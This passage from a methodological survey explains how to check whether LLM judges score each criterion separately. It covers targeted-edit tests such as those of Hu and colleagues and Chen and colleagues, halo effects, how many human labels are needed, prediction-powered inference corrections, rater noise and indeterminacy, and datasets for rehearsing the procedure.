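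Hu and colleagues tested what changed each score by editing 1,000 good texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data) in 18 ways each. Simple rules produced four types of edit, such as misspelling words or deleting a sentence, and GPT-4 produced the other 14 from ten handwritten examples of each. The judges then scored the originals and edited versions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Some criteria include others, so a spelling mistake should lower the scores for both grammaticality and readability, but not coherence.

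Forty annotators checked these expectations by comparing originals with edited versions. Their pooled judgments matched the expected result for 94.4 percent of the combinations of edit and criterion when they had detailed definitions of the criteria, and for 77 percent when they had only the criteria's names. Each combination received 16 judgments, but the check used only four source texts, so it supports the choice of edit types much better than it supports the thousands of individual edits.

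This table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell for one edit of each of five types:

| Edit (and its target) | Coherence | Grammaticality | Simplicity | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered sentences (coherence) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Spelling mistakes (grammaticality) | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Uncommon phrases (simplicity) | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
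| Conflicting facts (non-contradiction) | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Deleted sentence (informativeness) | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Only the row for uncommon phrases looks like the good judge's. Introducing conflicting facts produced an almost pure halo effect. In one summary, Brian says that other brands of tablet are better than Apple, and the edited version has him call Apple the best. The new sentence is just as grammatical, but edits of this type lowered grammaticality scores by an average of 2.78 points. Spelling mistakes affected grammaticality most, but they also lowered scores for coherence, simplicity and non-contradiction by more than a point. Reordering or deleting sentences hardly changed any scores, even those for coherence and informativeness, which the annotators thought should change.

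Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a fifth of the texts. It detected the targeted flaws better than GPT-3.5 did, but it also changed unrelated scores more. Prometheus did worst on both measures. A developer choosing between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by their correlations would have picked GPT-4, despite its larger changes to unrelated scores.

Rewriting the criteria didn't solve the problem. GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same with five versions of each definition, from a bare name to a full scoring guide. The same excessive reactions to grammar and contradictions appeared even when the prompt contained no criterion. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

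*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test that instead keeps the text fixed and reverses the criterion. An answer that passes "recommends seeing a doctor" should fail "does not recommend seeing a doctor". On 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, the verdict reversed in only 16.8 percent of pairs with Gemma and 32.2 percent with Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may be due to bad reversals, although the researchers checked the pairs of criteria by hand. Even so, the result fits Hu and colleagues' finding that the wording of a criterion can have little effect on a judge's verdict.

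The models Hu and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones still mix criteria. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) tested for this without editing any texts. They split texts into even ones, whose human score on one criterion was close to their other human scores, and uneven ones, whose score on that criterion was further from the others. A judge that relies on a general impression should do well on the even texts and badly on the uneven ones. On SummEval, averaged over the four criteria, correlation with human scores was lower for the uneven summaries by about 0.20 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.30 for Llama 3.3 70B. On a set of conversations, GPT-5.4 mini's average difference was only 0.09, and the difference was statistically significant for one of the four criteria.

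Errors in the human scores could also produce such a gap, since a score that differs from the others is more likely to be a mistake. But annotators agreed about equally on both groups of texts, and a method that checks a summary fact by fact showed no significant gap. For a developer, the main drawback of this test is that it requires human labels for every criterion, which targeted edits do not.

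### Changes of meaning and changes of style

In an experiment, Chen and colleagues examined one criterion in more depth, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They distinguished two ways of overclaiming. A scope edit makes a claim cover more cases, for example by extending a result about one river basin to all basins. A strength edit makes the claim more certain without changing which cases it covers, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially".

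Different model families wrote the edits, checked that the facts had stayed the same, and judged the claims. To establish the direction of each edit, three annotators saw the evidence with the original and edited sentences in random order, and said which sentence, if either, went beyond the evidence. An edit type stayed in the study only if pairs of annotators agreed at least 75 percent of the time.

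Of 478 pairs, 288 contained an edit that was supposed to change the claim, and the annotators confirmed that 246 of these did. The least successful type of edit restated a single observation as a general fact, with only 26 of 45 confirmed. If the researchers had scored the judge by the intended changes, they would have marked it wrong for correctly seeing no change in the other 19.

Chen and colleagues report two numbers for each judge. Invariance is the share of style-only edits after which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity is the share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes. The researchers converted the judges' grades into verdicts with a cut-off that kept each judge's invariance at 0.90 or higher.

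| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Scope edits | Strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
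| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

Sensitivity and invariance need to be read together. A judge that gives every claim the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. Averaging the two numbers would give both judges 0.5, though neither is useful. The judges here had a sensitivity of 0.319 and changed their verdicts after only 5.5 percent of style edits, so they were responding to meaning but missing about two changes in three. If they had changed their verdicts equally often after both kinds of edit, the 0.319 would not be evidence that they were responding to meaning.

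Repeatability is a separate property. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, but it gave the same grade only 41 percent of the time when it graded the same sentence twice. Without the style edits, one could not tell how much of its sensitivity came from this inconsistency.

The invariance figure of 0.945 is probably too high, because it doesn't cover length, one of the best-known things that sway judges. Chen and colleagues planned five kinds of style edit but dropped the two that lengthened a sentence, because annotators disagreed about them too often. The remaining three changed formatting, formality or clause order.

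All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits than to strength edits, by an average of 0.121 (confidence interval 0.052 to 0.189). Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 0.33 before the experiment and said they would treat anything below 0.10 as a refutation, so the result narrowly avoided refuting their prediction. The detection rates for the two groups also overlap. Judges noticed a deleted condition 37.9 percent of the time, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit, and a deleted hedge only 21.0 percent of the time. A grouping that the researchers devised afterward explains the differences between edit types somewhat better.

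Whichever grouping is best, a score can respond to one part of a quality and largely miss another. A developer who tested an "overclaiming" score only by changing "some" to "all" would overestimate how well it detects overclaiming. The judges in this study are mostly small, cheap models, so stronger ones may miss less.

Chen and colleagues have not carried out some planned parts of their study. They state in the abstract that scope and strength respond in opposite directions when a prompt demands accuracy, but later list this as not measured. They also have not run their planned test of whether combining several judges, or several runs of one judge, makes verdicts steadier without making them more sensitive. This omission is unfortunate because many developers rely on those remedies.

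Developers can automate both kinds of edit. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) presents software for generating edits that should reverse a verdict, as well as paraphrases and layout changes that shouldn't.

### Edits that change too much

It can be hard to change one quality and nothing else. Chen and colleagues wanted some edits to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, but the model that wrote them kept inserting phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In the first batch of 46, annotators judged that 67.4 percent of the edits had changed the claim. Rewriting the prompt three times didn't fix this, but a program that rejected sentences containing any phrase on a fixed list cut the share to 10.9 percent in a new batch.

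Strict limits on the editing model help reduce other side effects. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) prompts a model to damage a summary's content while keeping its length within 10 percent of the original and its grammar perfect. A developer can also check for side effects by having the model reverse its own edit, which *RATE* (2024) calls a rewrite of a rewrite. Suppose an answer scores 4.5 for accuracy, and a model tangles its sentences and then untangles them. If the restored answer scores 4.1, rewriting alone has lowered the score by 0.4 points, and the developer shouldn't blame the tangled sentences for that part of the drop in the tangled version's score.

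The expected table should include side effects that are real. If people agree that tangled sentences also hide information, the completeness score should fall, and that cell doesn't count against the judge. Hu and colleagues counted only the cells where the annotators agreed with the researchers' expectations.

None of this helps when nobody can write an edit that changes only one quality. Li and Chaturvedi give a summary's relevance as an example. Replacing an important point with a minor one changes which facts the summary contains and may also break its flow.

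### Artificial flaws

Inserted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. Hu and colleagues' misspelled summaries have errors in every sentence, which is rare in text from current chatbots. A judge that passes such a test might still miss the one subtle error in a real answer. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a judge that overlooks a deleted warning is unlikely to notice subtler omissions.

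The choice of flaw can also favor one judge over another. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) acknowledges this problem for automatic metrics and addresses it with several kinds of edit that imitate the errors of real systems.

In arithmetic, researchers can measure how closely artificial errors match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 solutions in which a model had made a natural mistake in multiplication, cut each one off just before the mistake, and generated 10,000 artificial errors at that point. The natural mistake was nearly always among them. Training on the artificial errors still didn't teach models to correct themselves, so even a close match doesn't guarantee that results from artificial errors carry over to natural ones. Exact matches are too much to expect in prose,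 but a developer can at least compare how often each type of error occurs in the edits and in real answers.

The developer can also edit in the opposite direction, by finding real answers with known mistakes, correcting one mistake in each, and checking that the accuracy score rises. This tests the model on natural mistakes, although the corrections are still artificial. It takes more work because someone has to find the mistakes first.

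### Right direction, wrong level

A judge can pass every edit test and still give the wrong scores. If it rates every answer's completeness one point too low, the scores for the original and edited versions fall by the same amount, so the table of changes stays the same unless scores reach the bottom of the scale.

Human judgments of how much a score should change rule out some of these errors. Sai and colleagues had 15 annotators rate from 0 to 10 how large a penalty each type of edit deserved, then compared that penalty with the fall in each metric's score, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1. If people think an added "not" should lower the score by 0.8 and a metric lowers it by 0.1, the metric moves in the right direction but its penalty is 0.7 too small. The annotators were fairly consistent, with a Kendall's tau of 0.79 between the average penalties from two random halves of the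 group. Damaging a text by different amounts is a check that takes less work, since a judge should take off more for three missing warnings than for one.

The profile claim depends on the judge being equally strict on each criterion, and neither check tests this. In the medicine example, the judge gave 5 for accuracy and 3 for completeness. Edits can show that the completeness score responds to missing information and the accuracy score to false statements, but not that the answer is less complete than it is accurate, because a judge that is stricter about completeness would respond to the edits in the same way.

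## Collecting a small set of human labels for each criterion

Human ratings of both criteria on a modest number of answers can show whether a judge is stricter about completeness than about accuracy, which targeted edits can't. Suppose people give 100 answers an average of 4.2 for accuracy and 3.9 for completeness, while the judge gives the same answers 4.3 and 3.1. The gap is 0.3 points in the human ratings and 1.2 in the judge's, so the judge is 0.9 points too hard on completeness relative to accuracy. Correcting for this shrinks the medicine answer's gap between 5 for accuracy and 3 for completeness from 2 points to about 1.1. If the difference between the judge's gap and the human gap has a standard deviation of 1 point across answers, 100 answers are enough to estimate the 0.9 to within about 0.2.

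### How many answers to label

Correlations take more labels. The usual calculation first converts the correlation $r$ to a scale on which its error is easy to work out:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

A correlation of 0.6 becomes a $z$ of 0.693. With 160 labeled answers, the standard error is 0.080, so the 95 percent interval for $z$ runs from 0.537 to 0.850. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.69, or about 0.1 on either side of 0.6.

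| Labeled answers | 95 percent interval if the observed correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 160 | 0.49 to 0.69 |
| 640 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

In the earlier example with overall ratings alone, the correlation between the judge's accuracy score and true accuracy could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99, no matter how many ratings the developer collected. Even ten direct labels give a narrower range. At the rate *iRULER* paid its tutors, one person's ratings of 160 essays would cost $188.

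The developer can use the same 160 answers for every criterion by having people rate each answer on all of them, preferably with different people rating different criteria to limit halo effects. The developer can then check whether the judge's accuracy score correlates more strongly with the accuracy labels than with the clarity labels. Suppose the correlations are 0.60 with accuracy and 0.45 with clarity, and the two sets of labels correlate 0.50 with each other. With 160 answers, the interval for the difference of 0.15 runs from 0.02 to 0.28, so the sample is only just large enough to show that the score follows the accuracy labels more closely.

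For yes-or-no criteria, the number of failures among the labels matters more than the total number of labels. If a tenth of answers omit a necessary warning, 160 labels will include about 16 failures. A judge that catches 11 of those 16 has an estimated detection rate of 69 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 44 to 86 percent.

Counting verdicts instead of answers makes a sample look larger than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, which people had graded against 27 yes-or-no criteria. The test set had 819 verdicts but only about 124 answers. Adding five graded examples to the judge's prompt raised its accuracy from 78.0 to 80.7 percent: 54 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. They treat this gain as only descriptive because verdicts on the same answer aren't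 independent. If the judge's errors on the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, the 819 verdicts provide about as much information as 390 independent ones.

### Which answers to label

If the judge gives an answer 4 for both accuracy and clarity, a human label can't show which quality each score measures, because swapping the scores would change nothing. Answers with very different scores for the two criteria can reveal a swap or a halo effect. These answers aren't typical, so a developer who labels extra ones has to reweight the results before describing the judge's general accuracy.

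Suppose the judge's accuracy and clarity scores are similar for 800 of 1,000 answers and far apart for the other 200. The developer randomly picks 80 answers from each group and compares the judge's accuracy verdicts with human labels.

| Judge's two scores | Answers | Labeled | Correct accuracy verdicts | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 800 | 80 | 72 (90%) | 10 |
| Far apart | 200 | 80 | 48 (60%) | 2.5 |

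The raw result is 120 correct out of 160, or 75 percent. The weighted result is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60, or 84 percent, which is the right estimate for all 1,000 answers. A simple random sample of 160 would estimate the overall 84 percent equally well, to within 6 points. But it would include only about 32 answers with divergent scores, so it would estimate their 60 percent to within 17 points instead of 11 and give less information about distinctness.

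Disagreement between two judges can show which criteria need labels most. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check research reports against experts' lists of criteria. The judges disagreed on 27.9 percent of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15 percent for criteria about depth and about listing items. At least one judge must therefore be wrong on about 14 percent or more of the verdicts about critical analysis.

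### Correcting many judge scores with a few labels

A developer may want to know what share of a chatbot's answers are incomplete, rather than how good the judge is. Suppose the judge has scored 5,000 answers, and people have labeled a random 200 of them and found 40 incomplete. The judge flags 32 of those 40 and wrongly flags 24 of the other 160, so it flags 28 percent of the labeled answers when the true figure is 20 percent. It flags 30 percent of the 4,800 unlabeled answers.

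Prediction-powered inference uses the labeled answers to correct the judge's average:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar h_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{unlabeled}} - \bar j_{\text{labeled}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the share that people call incomplete and $\bar j$ is the share that the judge flags. In the basic version $\lambda$ is 1, so the estimate is 20 + (30 − 28), or 22 percent. A later version, PPI++, sets $\lambda$ by how well the judge's flags track the human labels. In this example the best value is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 21 percent.

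The choice of $\lambda$ makes a difference. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of error of 5.5 points. The basic version gives 5.6, no better than ignoring the judge, because this judge makes so many mistakes. PPI++ gives about 4.6. According to a formula in Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, the variance is the human-only variance multiplied by

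$$1 - \frac{n_J}{n_M + n_J}\,\rho^2$$

where $n_M$ is the number of labeled answers, $n_J$ the number with only a judge's verdict, and $\rho$ the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. In the example $\rho$ is 0.58, and the 200 labels become worth about 295. Unlimited judge verdicts would raise that only to about 301, whereas a judge with a $\rho$ of 0.9 would raise it to about 900.

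Shen and colleagues propose a different method, constrained maximum likelihood. It estimates three quantities together, namely the share of failing answers, $\theta$, the share of failing answers that the judge flags (its true-positive rate, TPR), and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate, FPR). They determine how many answers the judge flags in total:

$$\text{share flagged} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$$

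With few labels, such an estimate can produce implausible error rates. The method therefore restricts both rates to ranges calculated from the labeled sample, by default 75 percent credible intervals. In the example, these ranges are about 71 to 86 percent for the true-positive rate and 12 to 19 percent for the false-positive rate. The unrestricted estimates lie inside them, so the result is still 21 percent.

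In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the gain from 10 percent more labels. A version that estimates the judge's error rates separately at different levels of the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30 percent. Both helped most when labels were scarce. But wrong limits cause an error that more data doesn't remove. If a fifth of answers fail, a mistake in the false-positive rate causes four times as much error as an equal mistake in the true-positive rate.

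The constrained method handles only yes-or-no labels, and like prediction-powered inference, it needs a labeled sample that represents the rest. If a developer labels the 200 answers that are easiest to rate, the judge's error rate on them may be far lower than on the other 4,800. A sample that over-represents divergent answers needs weights here too.

An accurate corrected average doesn't show that the model's scores measure the criterion. If the "completeness" column contained clarity scores, prediction-powered inference would still give an unbiased estimate of average completeness, because the correction comes from the human labels. The only sign of the error would be a smaller gain in precision. The correction also applies only to the average, so it can't identify which of the 5,000 answers are incomplete.

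### Mistakes in the human labels

These corrections treat human labels as the truth. Suppose 20 percent of answers are incomplete, but raters mislabel 10 percent of both the complete and the incomplete answers. They will call 26 percent incomplete, and the correction will move the judge's average toward 26 instead of 20. Collecting more labels from the same raters would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

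Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, describes a case where that assumption is doubtful. Researchers had people label 3,643 passages from speeches in the US Congress as favorable, neutral or hostile toward immigrants, with at least two people per passage. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.51 depending on the period. A model trained on the combined labels matched them only about 65 percent of the time. When its predictions were used directly, the estimated difference between the parties had a standard error of 0.003. A standard correction raised that to 0.020, so most of the apparent precision had come from ignoring the model's mistakes.

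Nakamura's own method also corrects for human mistakes, using several labels per text. In simulations with faulty human labels, the standard correction was substantially biased and Nakamura's method was less so. But the method assumes that a rater's mistakes don't depend on the true label or on what the text contains. Halo breaks this assumption, because a rater impressed by an answer's style may overlook a missing warning. Nakamura offers a test of the assumption that needs only a few labels from the researchers themselves.

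Raters' mistakes also lower correlations. If two raters' completeness labels correlate only 0.5, a judge that correlates 0.6 with true completeness will correlate about 0.42 with either rater's labels. With one rater per answer, a developer can't tell how much of the gap comes from the judge's errors and how much from the rater's, so at least some answers need a second rater.

### Answers with more than one reasonable rating

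Raters can disagree without either being wrong. For example, an answer may cover everything most patients need but omit a rare side effect, and a careful rater could call it either complete or incomplete. If the form requires a single choice, the label reflects both what the rater thought of the answer and how they decided a borderline case.

Suppose that of 100 answers, people consider 60 clearly complete, 20 clearly incomplete and 20 open to either verdict. When they have to choose, they mark those last 20 incomplete. Judge A gets all 80 clear answers right but marks the other 20 complete, so it agrees with the labels 80 percent of the time. Judge B marks those 20 incomplete but gets ten clear answers wrong, so it agrees 90 percent of the time. The developer would choose Judge B, although Judge A never gave an unreasonable verdict.

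Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm this can do in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models as judges. They measured performance by how well a judge filtered outputs or estimated how common a property was. Judges that looked best on single-choice labels performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen by a method that allows several acceptable ratings. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported a worst case of 34 percent, from an experiment on toxic comments with five judges.

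One task was judging fluency in SummEval, the set of news summaries that Hu and colleagues also used. When a judge called a summary not fluent, the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10 to 53 percent, depending on the judge. Choosing the judge by one common measure of agreement selected GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

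The human ratings in these experiments are partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only people's single choices. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about which other ratings people would have accepted, and they based that range on the judges' behavior. The 31 percent figure therefore shows what can go wrong, but real raters might resolve their doubts more like the judges do.

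Guerdan and colleagues suggest that a form include a clearly defined "maybe" option or ask raters to tick every rating they consider reasonable. If single-choice labels already exist, people can rate about 100 items in both ways, and the developer can use the results to estimate which other ratings would have been acceptable for the remaining items. In their experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing exactly how the two kinds of rating relate. If even that is impossible, they suggest comparing the full spread of human ratings with the spread of repeated ratings from the judge, rather than one majority label with one verdict.

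### Criteria on which raters can't agree

When people disagree about most answers, the criterion may be the problem. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail. Two of them, subjective wording and criteria that combine several demands, are likely to cause disagreement. If a criterion reads "explains the risks clearly and completely", one rater may fail a clear answer because it omits a risk, while another may pass it because it is clear. Splitting the criterion into one for clarity and one for completeness would remove that disagreement.

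A model can't reliably find such faults. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or report that there was none. It was right 56.7 percent of the time and correctly reported no fault for only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics. Asking two raters to explain their verdicts on ten disputed answers takes little effort and is likely to be more informative.

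After rewriting the criterion, the developer needs new labels on answers that were not used in the rewriting. If raters still disagree, the quality may be a matter of taste. The developer can then collect several ratings per answer and test whether the judge predicts how the ratings split, or the view of a particular group, such as patients or pharmacists. But for a criterion like "has a proper conclusion" in Baumartz and colleagues' economics task, where alpha was 0.04, the labels are too inconsistent to show whether any judge is right. It makes sense to stop reporting a separate score for such a criterion until someone defines it better.

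### Faults that direct labels reveal

Rao and Callison-Burch tested their judge on CHARM-100, a dataset of chatbot conversations. It has reference labels on six criteria and deliberately includes conflicts, such as replies that are well written but factually wrong. The judge's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference totals. But on length, the judge recognized 70 percent of the replies labeled too short and only 14 percent of those labeled too long. A developer with only the totals would have had little reason to suspect this weakness.

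The CHARM-100 labels are synthetic, like the conversations. A second round of annotation on 50 items agreed with the reference labels at an average kappa of 0.69, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

Other studies draw conclusions from a single criterion score, which makes direct labels more important. In *Beyond One Path*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents escape-room-style puzzles and had a judge score unsuccessful attempts for originality, elaboration and groundedness (whether the agent's reasoning justified its action). One existing method helped all four models find more solutions but lowered their originality scores. Park and colleagues conclude that the method searches more widely without producing new kinds of ideas. That conclusion depends on the originality score measuring what people would recognize as originality, so accuracy on average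 across the three criteria wouldn't be enough.

Some differences in such scores are too small to confirm with human labels. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest originality score, 2.764, and Qwen3-235B scored 2.755. If human originality ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, confirming this 0.009-point gap would take about 95,000 labeled attempts per model.

### Rehearsing on data with both kinds of rating

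A developer who can't yet collect criterion labels can at least test the planned procedure on someone else's data that has human ratings for both the whole and each criterion. The developer hides the criterion labels, creates proxy labels from the overall ratings, and uses these to choose among several judges. The developer then checks against the real labels to see how often the proxy labels were right and whether they led to the right judge.

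The second result matters more because the purpose is to choose a judge. It helps to include some deliberately bad judges, such as one with two columns swapped and one that repeats its overall verdict for every criterion. The judge that repeats its verdict would score higher than a perfect accuracy judge on copied labels, but lower on the real ones.

Wang, Lu and Zhai's hotel study was a trial run of this kind, and Xie and colleagues did something similar for the steps of mathematical solutions.

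Several datasets would suit a rehearsal for model judges, each with a drawback:

| Data | Criterion labels | Overall rating | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 27 yes-or-no criteria across four questions | Teaching assistants' scores | The scores are almost a fixed sum of the criteria |
| HelpSteer2 | Correctness, coherence, verbosity and others | Helpfulness | The same person rated the answer and its parts |
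| ICLE++ | Ten essay traits | Overall essay quality | Annotators scored the traits just before the whole |
| CHARM-100 | Accuracy, naturalness and others | "Satisfaction" could serve | Synthetic labels |

SummEval has human ratings on four criteria but no overall rating. A developer could average the four, but would then know the formula behind the overall rating, which developers rarely do in practice. The physician labels in HealthBench record whether an answer meets a particular criterion, so they are also more useful for checking a judge's criterion scores directly.

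Most of these drawbacks make a procedure look better in a rehearsal than it would in real use. In RiceChem, a weighted sum of the criteria explains at least 98.5 percent of the variance in scores on three of the four questions, so inferring the parts from the whole should be easier than with ordinary ratings. When the same person rates the whole and the parts, their general impression affects both, and overall ratings from people who never considered the criteria will probably be a poorer guide to the parts. Failing a rehearsal is therefore good evidence against a procedure, but a procedure that passes under these favorable conditions may still fail on ordinary ratings.

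A pass is also stronger evidence if the two datasets are similar. Without criterion labels, the developer can compare the spread of overall ratings, the correlations among the judge's criterion scores, and the correlation of each score with the overall rating. But two datasets can match on all three and still differ in how the overall rating relates to true completeness. Labeling 50 of the developer's own answers for completeness would test that relationship directly.
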